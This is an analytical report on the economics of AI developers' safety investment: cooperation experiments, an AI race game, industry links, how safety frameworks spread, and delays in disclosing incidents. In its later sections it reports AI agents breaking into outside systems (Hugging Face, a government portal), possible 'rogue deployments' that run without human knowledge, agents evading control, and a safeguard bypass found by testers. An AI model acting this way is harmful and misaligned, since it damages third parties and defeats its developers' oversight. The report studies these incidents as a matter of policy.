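If all six players were permanently linked, defectors would always earn more than cooperators. Partner choice helps because it excludes defectors from some of the benefits, but it works poorly when there are few cooperators.

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested 1,529 people in 90 networks and found that cooperation did best when the links between people changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even to defectors.

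Partner choice also changes how people respond to one another. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found that people in changing networks were less sensitive to their neighbours' cooperation, although selfishness remained contagious. They suggest that someone surrounded by defectors may still cooperate to attract better partners.

People also need to know which partners to drop. *Know Thy Neighbor* shows that when people can change partners, having to pay for information about them can reduce cooperation. Developers may face the same problem if they have to spend heavily to learn how carefully a partner tests its systems.

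### Rivals can't leave one another

In these experiments, dropping a defector ends all interaction between the two players. An AI developer can end a research partnership with a rival or stop warning it about flaws, but the two still compete for customers, and the rival still benefits from the developer's precautions against catastrophe and can cause a catastrophe that harms the developer.

Developers can therefore use partner choice to deter free riding on a global good only by withdrawing some other benefit. In the original six-developer example, D gains 0.5 per period by not investing. If each of its five rivals also shares research worth *v* to D and would stop sharing if D didn't invest, D would lose 5*v*, so the threat works once *v* exceeds 0.1. This threshold is low, at least when D has no large prize to win by cutting its investment.

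The threat also works only if rivals already share valuable research and D can't get it from public papers. Customers and employees can leave a developer entirely, so they have more of the freedom that participants had in the experiments.

### An AI race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play the race game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main regression covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

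Each person played a company racing against one other company. Every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them 1.5. They earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced further won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it.

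Only participants who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race because of unsafe choices. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for those who had always been unsafe, and proportionally lower for those who had been unsafe less often.

The next table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds.

| Conduct | Expected payoff, maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
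|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once, against a safe rival | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the lowest risk, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At the higher risks, always being unsafe is a poor way to beat a safe rival, but being unsafe once is very profitable because it wins the whole prize and adds a risk of only 10 percent, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

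From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, both in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and in the group with 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent. The profit from a single unsafe round is almost the same at both levels, which may help explain why they weren't. The researchers had also predicted that people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, would be related to their conduct in the race, but they found no relation.

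The 10 percent group was added later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. One figure caption reverses the difference between this group and the 60 percent group, but the summary table and the discussion contradict the caption. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk, because the groups took part at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

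After these predictions failed, the researchers explored what else might explain unsafe choices. The rival's previous choice was the strongest predictor in the main regression. For a player who had just been safe and was in an average position in the race, the odds of being unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise an even chance of being unsafe to about 65 percent.

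The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance gives a weaker effect. Its coefficient of 0.282 means the odds rise by a third, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This regression allows for some pairs being generally more unsafe than others, so part of the larger estimate may reflect those differences rather than one player's response to the other. They caution that neither estimate isolates a causal effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

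The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice were lower the further behind they were.

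### From pairs to firms

A two-player experiment is a poor test of local interaction because neither player has distant rivals. Each player sees everything the other does, and no third player can hide a cut in safety investment or pass on news of one. Retaliation hurts only the rival who was unsafe, because there are no other neighbours. The risk in the experiment was also private, so one player's caution did not protect the other from a setback.

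The players were also individuals with a few pounds at stake, and a race lasted only minutes. A company has managers, lawyers and safety staff who may disagree, and it can spend months deciding how to respond. It might therefore be less likely than a player to react to a single unsafe release, or more likely if its investors demand an immediate answer.

Even so, the race adds some evidence that people respond in kind to a visible rival, as they did in Aragón and in Suri and Watts's games. Whether companies do the same is uncertain, and the experiment can't show how they would respond to rivals they can't see. In a closer test, six teams would be placed on a ring, each would see only its two neighbours, and a failure by any team would harm all six.

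## How AI developers are linked through talent, hardware and public releases

The network connecting real AI developers grew out of hiring, chip purchases, shareholdings and published work, each of which connects a somewhat different set of companies. This matters because clustering can protect safety investment only if the companies that affect a developer's payoff are largely the ones it copies.

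### Staff who change laboratories

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about twelve people for every one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

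Engineers who change employers make it easier for AI developers to imitate each other. They take unwritten know-how with them, as Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. This presumably includes which safety tests found problems and which ones managers skipped.

Contracts slow the spread of knowledge through hiring. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was holding some researchers to clauses that bar them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, by which time some of their knowledge is out of date. California, where most of the American laboratories have their main offices, generally refuses to enforce such clauses. Confidentiality agreements apply there too, but they are better at protecting documents and trade secrets than at stopping researchers from using their experience elsewhere. Agreements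 not to criticise a former employer obstruct news about safety more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, criticises Meta for enforcing one, while Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

Hiring is also a payoff link, because A's safety investment can make B's more expensive. The models described so far leave this out, because in them a neighbour's investment is never harmful. Small laboratories suffer most from the competition for staff. Fortune (2026) found that newer laboratories can rarely match the cash that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

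If a developer cuts safety investment, its staff could in principle punish it by leaving. Jan Leike did so in 2024, when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and complained that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But current and former DeepMind staff interviewed by Nolan attributed the recent departures there to money, morale, shares in rivals that had yet to go public, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Nearly as many people who left DeepMind went to Meta as to Anthropic, although Meta's safety grades are much lower. Safety seems to be a minor motive for most people who move.

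Companies founded by people who leave a competitor come closer to death-birth updating than any established firm does. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* describes how Mira Murati brought roughly 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines Lab, which later lost founders to OpenAI and Meta. But a new company need not copy its founders' last employer. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI because he disagreed with its commercial direction, and then founded a company that emphasises safety.

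### Chips, clouds and shareholders

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and develop their own models. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, whose models compete with theirs.

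Shared hardware links developers mainly through their payoffs. When chips are scarce, one developer's order delays another's, and safety work increases the demand for chips. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power. A security flaw in a shared cloud provider's data centres would also expose all its customers at once.

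Two developers don't learn about each other's safety work just by renting hardware from the same provider. The provider has strong commercial reasons to keep each customer's information confidential, so sharing a supplier hardly helps developers monitor or imitate each other.

A supplier that holds shares in several developers could have a reason to favour safety that no single developer has. In the original six-developer example, where an investment costs 1 and returns 0.5 to every developer, a supplier with a small stake in only one developer loses when that developer invests. With equal stakes in two developers, it breaks even when either invests, and with equal stakes in three or more, it gains when any of them invests. However, a minority shareholder may have little say over a safety budget, and a supplier that owns a laboratory outright also wants that laboratory to beat its competitors.

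### Papers, products and open weights

Public releases reach all developers at once, so they link the industry in a complete network, where each developer can observe what every other releases. Any rival can read a paper or pay for access to a model through its API, the interface that lets outside software use it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival can run the model on its own computers and modify it.

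Releases affect rivals' payoffs by taking their customers and pushing prices down. They also give rivals information and invite imitation, but both concern what a system can do more than the care that went into it. A rival can test a released model for dangerous behaviour without learning how many weeks its developer spent on testing or which other systems the developer held back.

AI developers' papers now reveal less than they used to. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and Nolan adds that researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. A method that reveals a flaw in one company's model may well reveal the same flaw in others, so publishing such work would help rivals make their systems safer.

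### Five developers or nine

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition used. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, define a "frontier five" as the companies that lead in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading companies, these five plus Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France.

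Each of the five developers probably competes with the other four, because they sell general-purpose models to overlapping groups of customers and at least four of them hire from the same small pool of people. For nine developers, the estimate is four to eight rivals each, depending on how many customers would switch between companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba.

The following benefit-to-cost ratios come from the small-population threshold for copying, under its most favourable update rule. The threshold assumes that every developer has the same number of equally strong links.

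| Developers | Rivals of each | Required *b*/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | never favoured |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | never favoured |
| 9 | 4 | 28 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.8 |

Only the rows with two rivals look at all promising, and there is no sign that any of these developers deals with so few. Uneven links could help if each developer concentrated on one or two partners, but with five developers the effective degree would have to fall below 2.5. The DeepMind leavers who joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI split almost evenly among the three, which gives an effective degree of 2.85. Even if all five developers divided their dealings this way and ignored everyone else, copying would not favour safety investment.

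A small, densely linked industry hinders shared safety investment less when developers can retaliate against a rival that cuts its investment, as in the repeated games. But they have to see the cut to retaliate, and public products don't guarantee that they will.

### Two thousand other companies

There are many more AI companies besides the frontier developers, including regional developers, firms that adapt open-weight models, and businesses that build products on other companies' systems. Li and colleagues used employment records to map how AI workers moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. Their US network for 2022 contains 2,255 firms. One firm exchanged staff with 711 others, while most had only a few partners.

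This looks much more like the networks in the simulations. As a rough guide, a company with ten partners would need a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10.1.

Neighbourhoods also differ by region. The most central companies in the American network are mostly technology firms, led by Amazon and Alphabet. In Europe, the most central are consultancies and manufacturers such as Accenture, Capgemini and Airbus, and in Southeast Asia they are technology platforms and banks. A regional developer may compete mainly with others that serve the same language or industry. Li and colleagues kept only moves within each region, so their data can't show how separate the regions are, and the data don't cover China.

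Exchanging staff with a company is also different from competing with it or suffering from its accidents. Suppose a firm copies the ten companies it hires from and competes with ten companies, only two of which it also hires from. By Ohtsuki and colleagues' formula for separate networks, the required benefit-to-cost ratio is 50.

The links also change over time. Li and colleagues define the core of each network as the top tenth of firms by centrality. In the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of core firms stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent for other kinds of work. If every core firm had the same chance of staying each year, only a fifth would remain for five years in a row. The very largest firms are surely more stable, but a model with fixed neighbours describes the other firms poorly.

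The models of local interaction fit the wider industry best where the harms are ordinary product failures. When a company sells a medical chatbot in one country and it fails, the failure harms mainly the company's own customers and the reputation of similar products, so the company's precautions are close to a local good. The company depends on an upstream developer to address dangers that originate in the underlying model. A small developer that publishes powerful open weights is an exception, because anyone in the world can misuse its model, even if its market is local.

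### One industry or two

If AI developers form clusters, the most likely boundary is between the United States and China. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to the most advanced chips since 2022, the two groups answer to different governments, and each hires mostly in its own country.

Published safety policies show a similar divide. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and the number of signatories later grew to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had done so by late 2025. In total, eight of the twenty had not published one. If nationality had made no difference, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among those eight would have been about 5 percent.

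The other five fit the boundary less neatly. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an AI evaluation organisation, shows that France's Mistral, America's Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had no framework either. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. In the Future of Life Institute's grades, the five American companies average 1.78 on a scale where an A is worth 4, against 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. But the American scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI, below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe.

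American developers also treat Chinese rivals as neighbours. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such proposal depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms they can all verify. A developer that felt sheltered from Chinese competition would not need that condition. Chinese companies also publish open weights that firms everywhere can run, and the harm from a catastrophe caused by one of their models might spread beyond China.

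Even a sharp divide between the two countries would do little to help the copying mechanism sustain safety investment. Suppose there are eight developers, four in each country. Each has 95 percent of its dealings with the other three at home, spread equally, and 5 percent with the four abroad. The required benefit-to-cost ratio is then 14.6. It rises to 33 if 10 percent of dealings cross the border, and no ratio is high enough if a seventh or more do. Even if almost no dealings cross the border, the ratio stays above 9, because each national group is itself a small, well-mixed population.

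The divide probably matters more for enforcement, because a government can impose the same inspections and penalties on all the developers under it, but nobody can easily impose them across the border.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best available test of whether developers imitate one another, because they are public and dated. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023. Anthropic followed with the first framework in September of that year.

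| When the framework appeared | Companies | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | METR's proposal, and perhaps one another |
| After the summit, by December 2025 | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | The promise made at Seoul, and later law |

At most two companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could have copied a rival before governments became involved, and both may have been responding to METR instead. The other nine had all made a public promise. That promise drew on the three existing frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. So the practice spread from a few leading developers to the rest through a summit. The UK government, which co-chaired the summit, had also argued that publishing safety policies would help companies share good practice.

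AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) finds that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies have the same "bones": companies test for dangerous capabilities during development, then add safeguards if the tests find any. This similarity doesn't show whether the companies copied one another or each followed METR's proposal, because either would lead to similar policies.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision found in any of the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so companies have copied the general form of their rivals' frameworks but not most of the stronger commitments. On 16 of the criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the frontier five. For example,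 G42, from the United Arab Emirates, has a dedicated committee of managers to oversee AI risk, which none of the other eleven companies has copied. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Legal requirements may now also explain why developers' safety frameworks are similar. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give one to regulators. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the versions in force at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI late that year, all dated between 15 April and 22 September. The EU published its code in July. Mutual imitation and a common deadline would explain such close dates equally well.

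A later document more clearly separates the influence of regulation from that of rivals. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to match the Californian and European rules, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which were not among the risk categories METR had found in the older one (biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement). OpenAI appears to have added them in response to regulation, and would not have needed a rival to copy.

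Companies also learn from their own accidents. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI denied acting only because of the breach, and that its next system was approaching a critical threshold anyway. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to its own results, which hindered investment in the copying models but here led a firm to invest more. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. This suggests that one developer's bad news can prompt another to check its records, which is closer to learning from information than to copying success.

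Retreat from safety commitments can also spread. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The Future of Life Institute has since listed four of those eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) among developers that weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them cited competitors as a reason.

Several safety frameworks explicitly make a developer's commitments depend on its competitors. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause under which Anthropic might have lowered its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on a release. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would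 "uniquely" make a threat possible.

Under rules like these, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone, as in the weakest-link game, even if it isn't a close competitor. DeepMind measures some dangers against models that are already widely available, so a company that shares no customers with DeepMind could shift that baseline by publishing open weights. Anthropic, however, promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government for regulation if it ever used its clause.

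### Suppliers as hubs

Suppliers have more links than any developer, but they can't spread safe conduct as hubs did in the simulated AI races, because developers don't copy chip manufacturers when deciding how to test their models. Suppliers' influence comes from their ability to withhold supplies, so they could act as enforcers like those in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

A supplier can enforce rules on AI developers only if it knows when they have broken them, but the suppliers with the most bargaining power see the least of what developers do. A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses, but it can't tell from the total whether the customer was training a more capable model or testing one for danger. A chip designer sees even less once it has delivered the chips, and the manufacturer may know only which designs it produced. The manufacturer is also much harder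 to replace, because a developer can switch cloud providers with some trouble but hardly anyone can find an alternative to TSMC.

Suppliers also have mixed reasons to insist on safety. A provider that charges for computing power earns more when a customer monitors its models more closely, as OpenAI now does. It earns less, or at least sells less in future, when a customer stops training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold. Suppliers have least reason to encourage going slower, the kind of safety investment that mattered most in Gan's race model.

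A catastrophe would hurt suppliers too, and those that own shares in a developer would lose part of their investment. An ordinary failure costs them much less. If a developer's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the developer faces the lawsuits and the supplier keeps its fees, unless a court or contract shifts the cost to the supplier. A cloud provider that demanded expensive precautions on its own would risk losing the developer to another provider. Suppliers thus face their own free-rider problem, though it might be easier to solve because there are only a handful of them.

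Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among the twelve companies with published frameworks, but these policies mainly cover the models each company develops itself. Amazon's, for example, applies when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses a threshold. Amazon also commits to sharing information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so a supplier can help warn developers without policing them.

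Governments have used their leverage more forcefully. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days under export-control rules, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Export controls on chips similarly require suppliers to refuse certain customers. If the law also required suppliers to check a developer's safety work, they would not have to fear losing business to more lenient competitors, at least among suppliers under the same law.

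## What AI developers can see of each other's safety work

AI companies learn much more from public releases about one another's products than about their safety work. A rival can test a new model and read any safety policy its developer has published, but it can't see the developer's safety budget, how much computing power went into safety research, which tests the developer skipped, or how the developer's staff use stronger unreleased models.

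Companies occasionally announce how much they plan to spend on safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Rivals can't tell how much of that money is new or what it will pay for. Computing power is even harder to observe. Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

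Going slower was the safety investment that did the most good in Gan's race model, but rivals can learn little about it from public release dates. They see when an AI model came out and have to guess when it would have come out with less testing. A developer can say it delayed a release for safety, but it could say the same if the release were late for another reason.

### Cards, grades and outside testers

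Much of what developers publish about their own testing is in system cards, which accompany new models and describe tests and results. A rival can repeat some of the tests on the released model, but it can't see tests that the developer ran and left out of the card. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected for its safety index, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". One company declined to name its outside testers.

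Independent indexes make companies easier to compare, but they depend on public documents and on what companies choose to tell the graders. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, quotes OpenAI's description of its training data and finds the exact methods of acquiring the data unclear. Graders can't fill such gaps themselves. New editions come out months apart, so a grade may describe a company's practices from before its latest model.

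Outside evaluators see more, though they often report late. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk by automating research. METR (2026) concluded on 8 May that the report did not adequately support this claim, noting that the claim rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also came at least seven weeks after the report, on 20 October and 5 November.

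The best public source on internal deployment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

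METR let companies leave the exercise silently until they had approved any non-public information for the report. A missing name could therefore mean that a company refused, left or was never asked. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because it depends on good relations with them. But rivals need comparisons to respond to a company that cut its safety work. Readers learn that agents in four companies might evade control, but not which company monitors them worst.

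Government institutes also test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that allowed an attack to succeed about half the time. This helped OpenAI fix its product, but rivals learn of such work only if somebody publishes it. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version.

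Rival developers have tested each other's models at least once. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in late August. This resembles the mutual observation in the repeated games, but the tests covered only finished models from two companies over a few weeks, and neither company saw the other's budget.

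Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how quickly members share it or what they hold back. A warning about a flaw also doesn't show how much its sender spends looking for flaws.

| Source | Who sees it | How late | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Everyone | Around release | Some results, but not omissions |
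| Safety indexes | Everyone | Months | Public documents, but not survey answers |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator sees the evidence, everyone else a report | Often two months or more | Rarely |
| Government institutes | The institute, and others if somebody publishes | Varies | Rarely |
| Tests of each other's models | Both companies, then everyone | Under three months in 2025 | Yes, for released models |
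| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Unknown | Unknown |

### How long bad news takes

Most of these sources describe what a developer planned or tested. Incidents can show whether its precautions worked, but developers often report them late. The next table gives dates for several cases from 2026, with a dash where there is no firm date.

| Case | When it happened | When the company found out | When outsiders learned of it |
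|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Anthropic | From April | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| OpenAI agent and an Australian government portal | June | August | September (the government) |
| At least three other OpenAI cases | – | 25 May | 16 September |
| Another OpenAI case | – | 9 July | 16 September |
| Another OpenAI case | – | 9 August | 16 September |

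The discovery dates in the last three rows come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* and imply that the cases became public 114, 69 and 38 days after OpenAI knew of them. The oldest case that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September dates from October 2025, about eleven months earlier. The Hugging Face case became public fastest, probably because there was a victim to notice it. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

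The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also took months to disclose incidents. In some cases, companies disclosed incidents only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

An earlier evaluation can't make up for a late disclosure. METR published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. On 9 July OpenAI discovered a problem that had occurred during the training of that model series, and it told the public on 16 September. For almost twelve weeks, anyone relying on METR's summary could not have known about the problem.

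OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the same day, sets out how the company will disclose such cases. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward ones within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The targets also have no effect until someone at OpenAI notices a problem, which took about two months in the Australian case.

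OpenAI also decides which cases to disclose. Its officials knew about its agents' activity on a German wiki in the spring of 2026 but chose not to report it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

### What delay does to deterrence

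Late news weakens deterrence because a developer that cuts safety investment keeps the savings until its rivals find out. Suppose seven developers can all observe one another, value next year half as much as this year, and need a year to respond to a cut. The formula for repeated games implies that each can sustain an investment of 9 if news of a cut is prompt, 6.4 if it is three months late, and 2.5 if it is eleven months late, as in OpenAI's oldest case.

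Faster responses can make up for some of the delay. If rivals needed only six months to respond, they could still sustain an investment of 9 when the news was three months late, but only 5.1 when it was eleven months late. Cuts that are never discovered do more damage. If a permanent cut has only a 50% chance of ever becoming known, and rivals learn of it promptly if at all but need a year to respond, the threat of their response sustains an investment of only 2.25.

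These figures are based on the assumption that rivals eventually learn of the cut itself. An incident is only a hint of a cut, because careful developers can have incidents too, and those that monitor their systems closely will find more of them. OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. If rivals, customers and courts judge companies by the number of disclosures, they will punish those that monitor most closely.

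California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations yet. Other developers will probably consider the lawsuit when deciding whether to publish their own figures.

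The attorney general's office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena power can struggle to learn what happened, and rival developers don't have that power.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

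Both conditions depend on things that AI developers can at least partly observe. Developers can tell fairly well from released models who is ahead, although a rival may have a stronger model in-house. Outsiders can also probe a released system's safeguards. Neither condition would apply if a rival quietly halved its safety staff.

Anthropic's condition does not fit the repeated games well, because in them developers stay careful as long as their rivals do. Even a rival that spends heavily on safety could give Anthropic a reason not to pause by being close behind. OpenAI's clause is closer to retaliation, and could deter a rival from releasing an unsafe system if the rival feared a less careful OpenAI more than it wanted the sales.

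Financial Express reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised companies for saying they would be responsible only if others were. OpenAI's own clause is a mild version of the same condition.

What the companies did in August and September 2026 is better evidence than their policies, but it is hard to interpret.

| Step | What a rival had done | What else could explain it |
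|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August | Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training, as it announced on 31 August | OpenAI had announced a pause | Anthropic's own incidents |
| Altman promised embedded evaluators on 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised them | Public pressure after the Hugging Face incident |
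| OpenAI announced a much wider pause by 25 September | No known pause on this scale | A new incident at OpenAI on 20 September |

Each company paused after trouble of its own, which is enough to explain the pause. The timing doesn't suggest close coordination either. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three days before Anthropic announced its pauses, so OpenAI can't have been responding to that announcement.

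Altman's explicit promise to match Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators (outside researchers who work inside a company) is a better example of one developer responding to another. But a promise is the most visible and least demanding kind of safety investment. Visible support for restraint also spread to only some companies. The Business Times reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei's wider proposal to slow development, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for continued rapid development.

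Politics and law probably influenced OpenAI as well. It published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed a safety bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI linked its new evaluators to a commitment it had made at the White House. If developers respond mainly to their own incidents and to outside pressure, a rival's example may matter less than whether incidents become public.

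### Evaluators on the inside

Embedded evaluators could publish information that otherwise only a company's staff can see. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools. The next table compares this arrangement with the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
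| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed separately for each project |
| Contact with employees | As with a colleague, apart from a few subjects | Limited, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may redact confidential information |

METR can also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The excluded categories include customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. A rival therefore can't expect to learn Anthropic's technical secrets from the reports, but it could learn whether Anthropic's safety work matches its claims.

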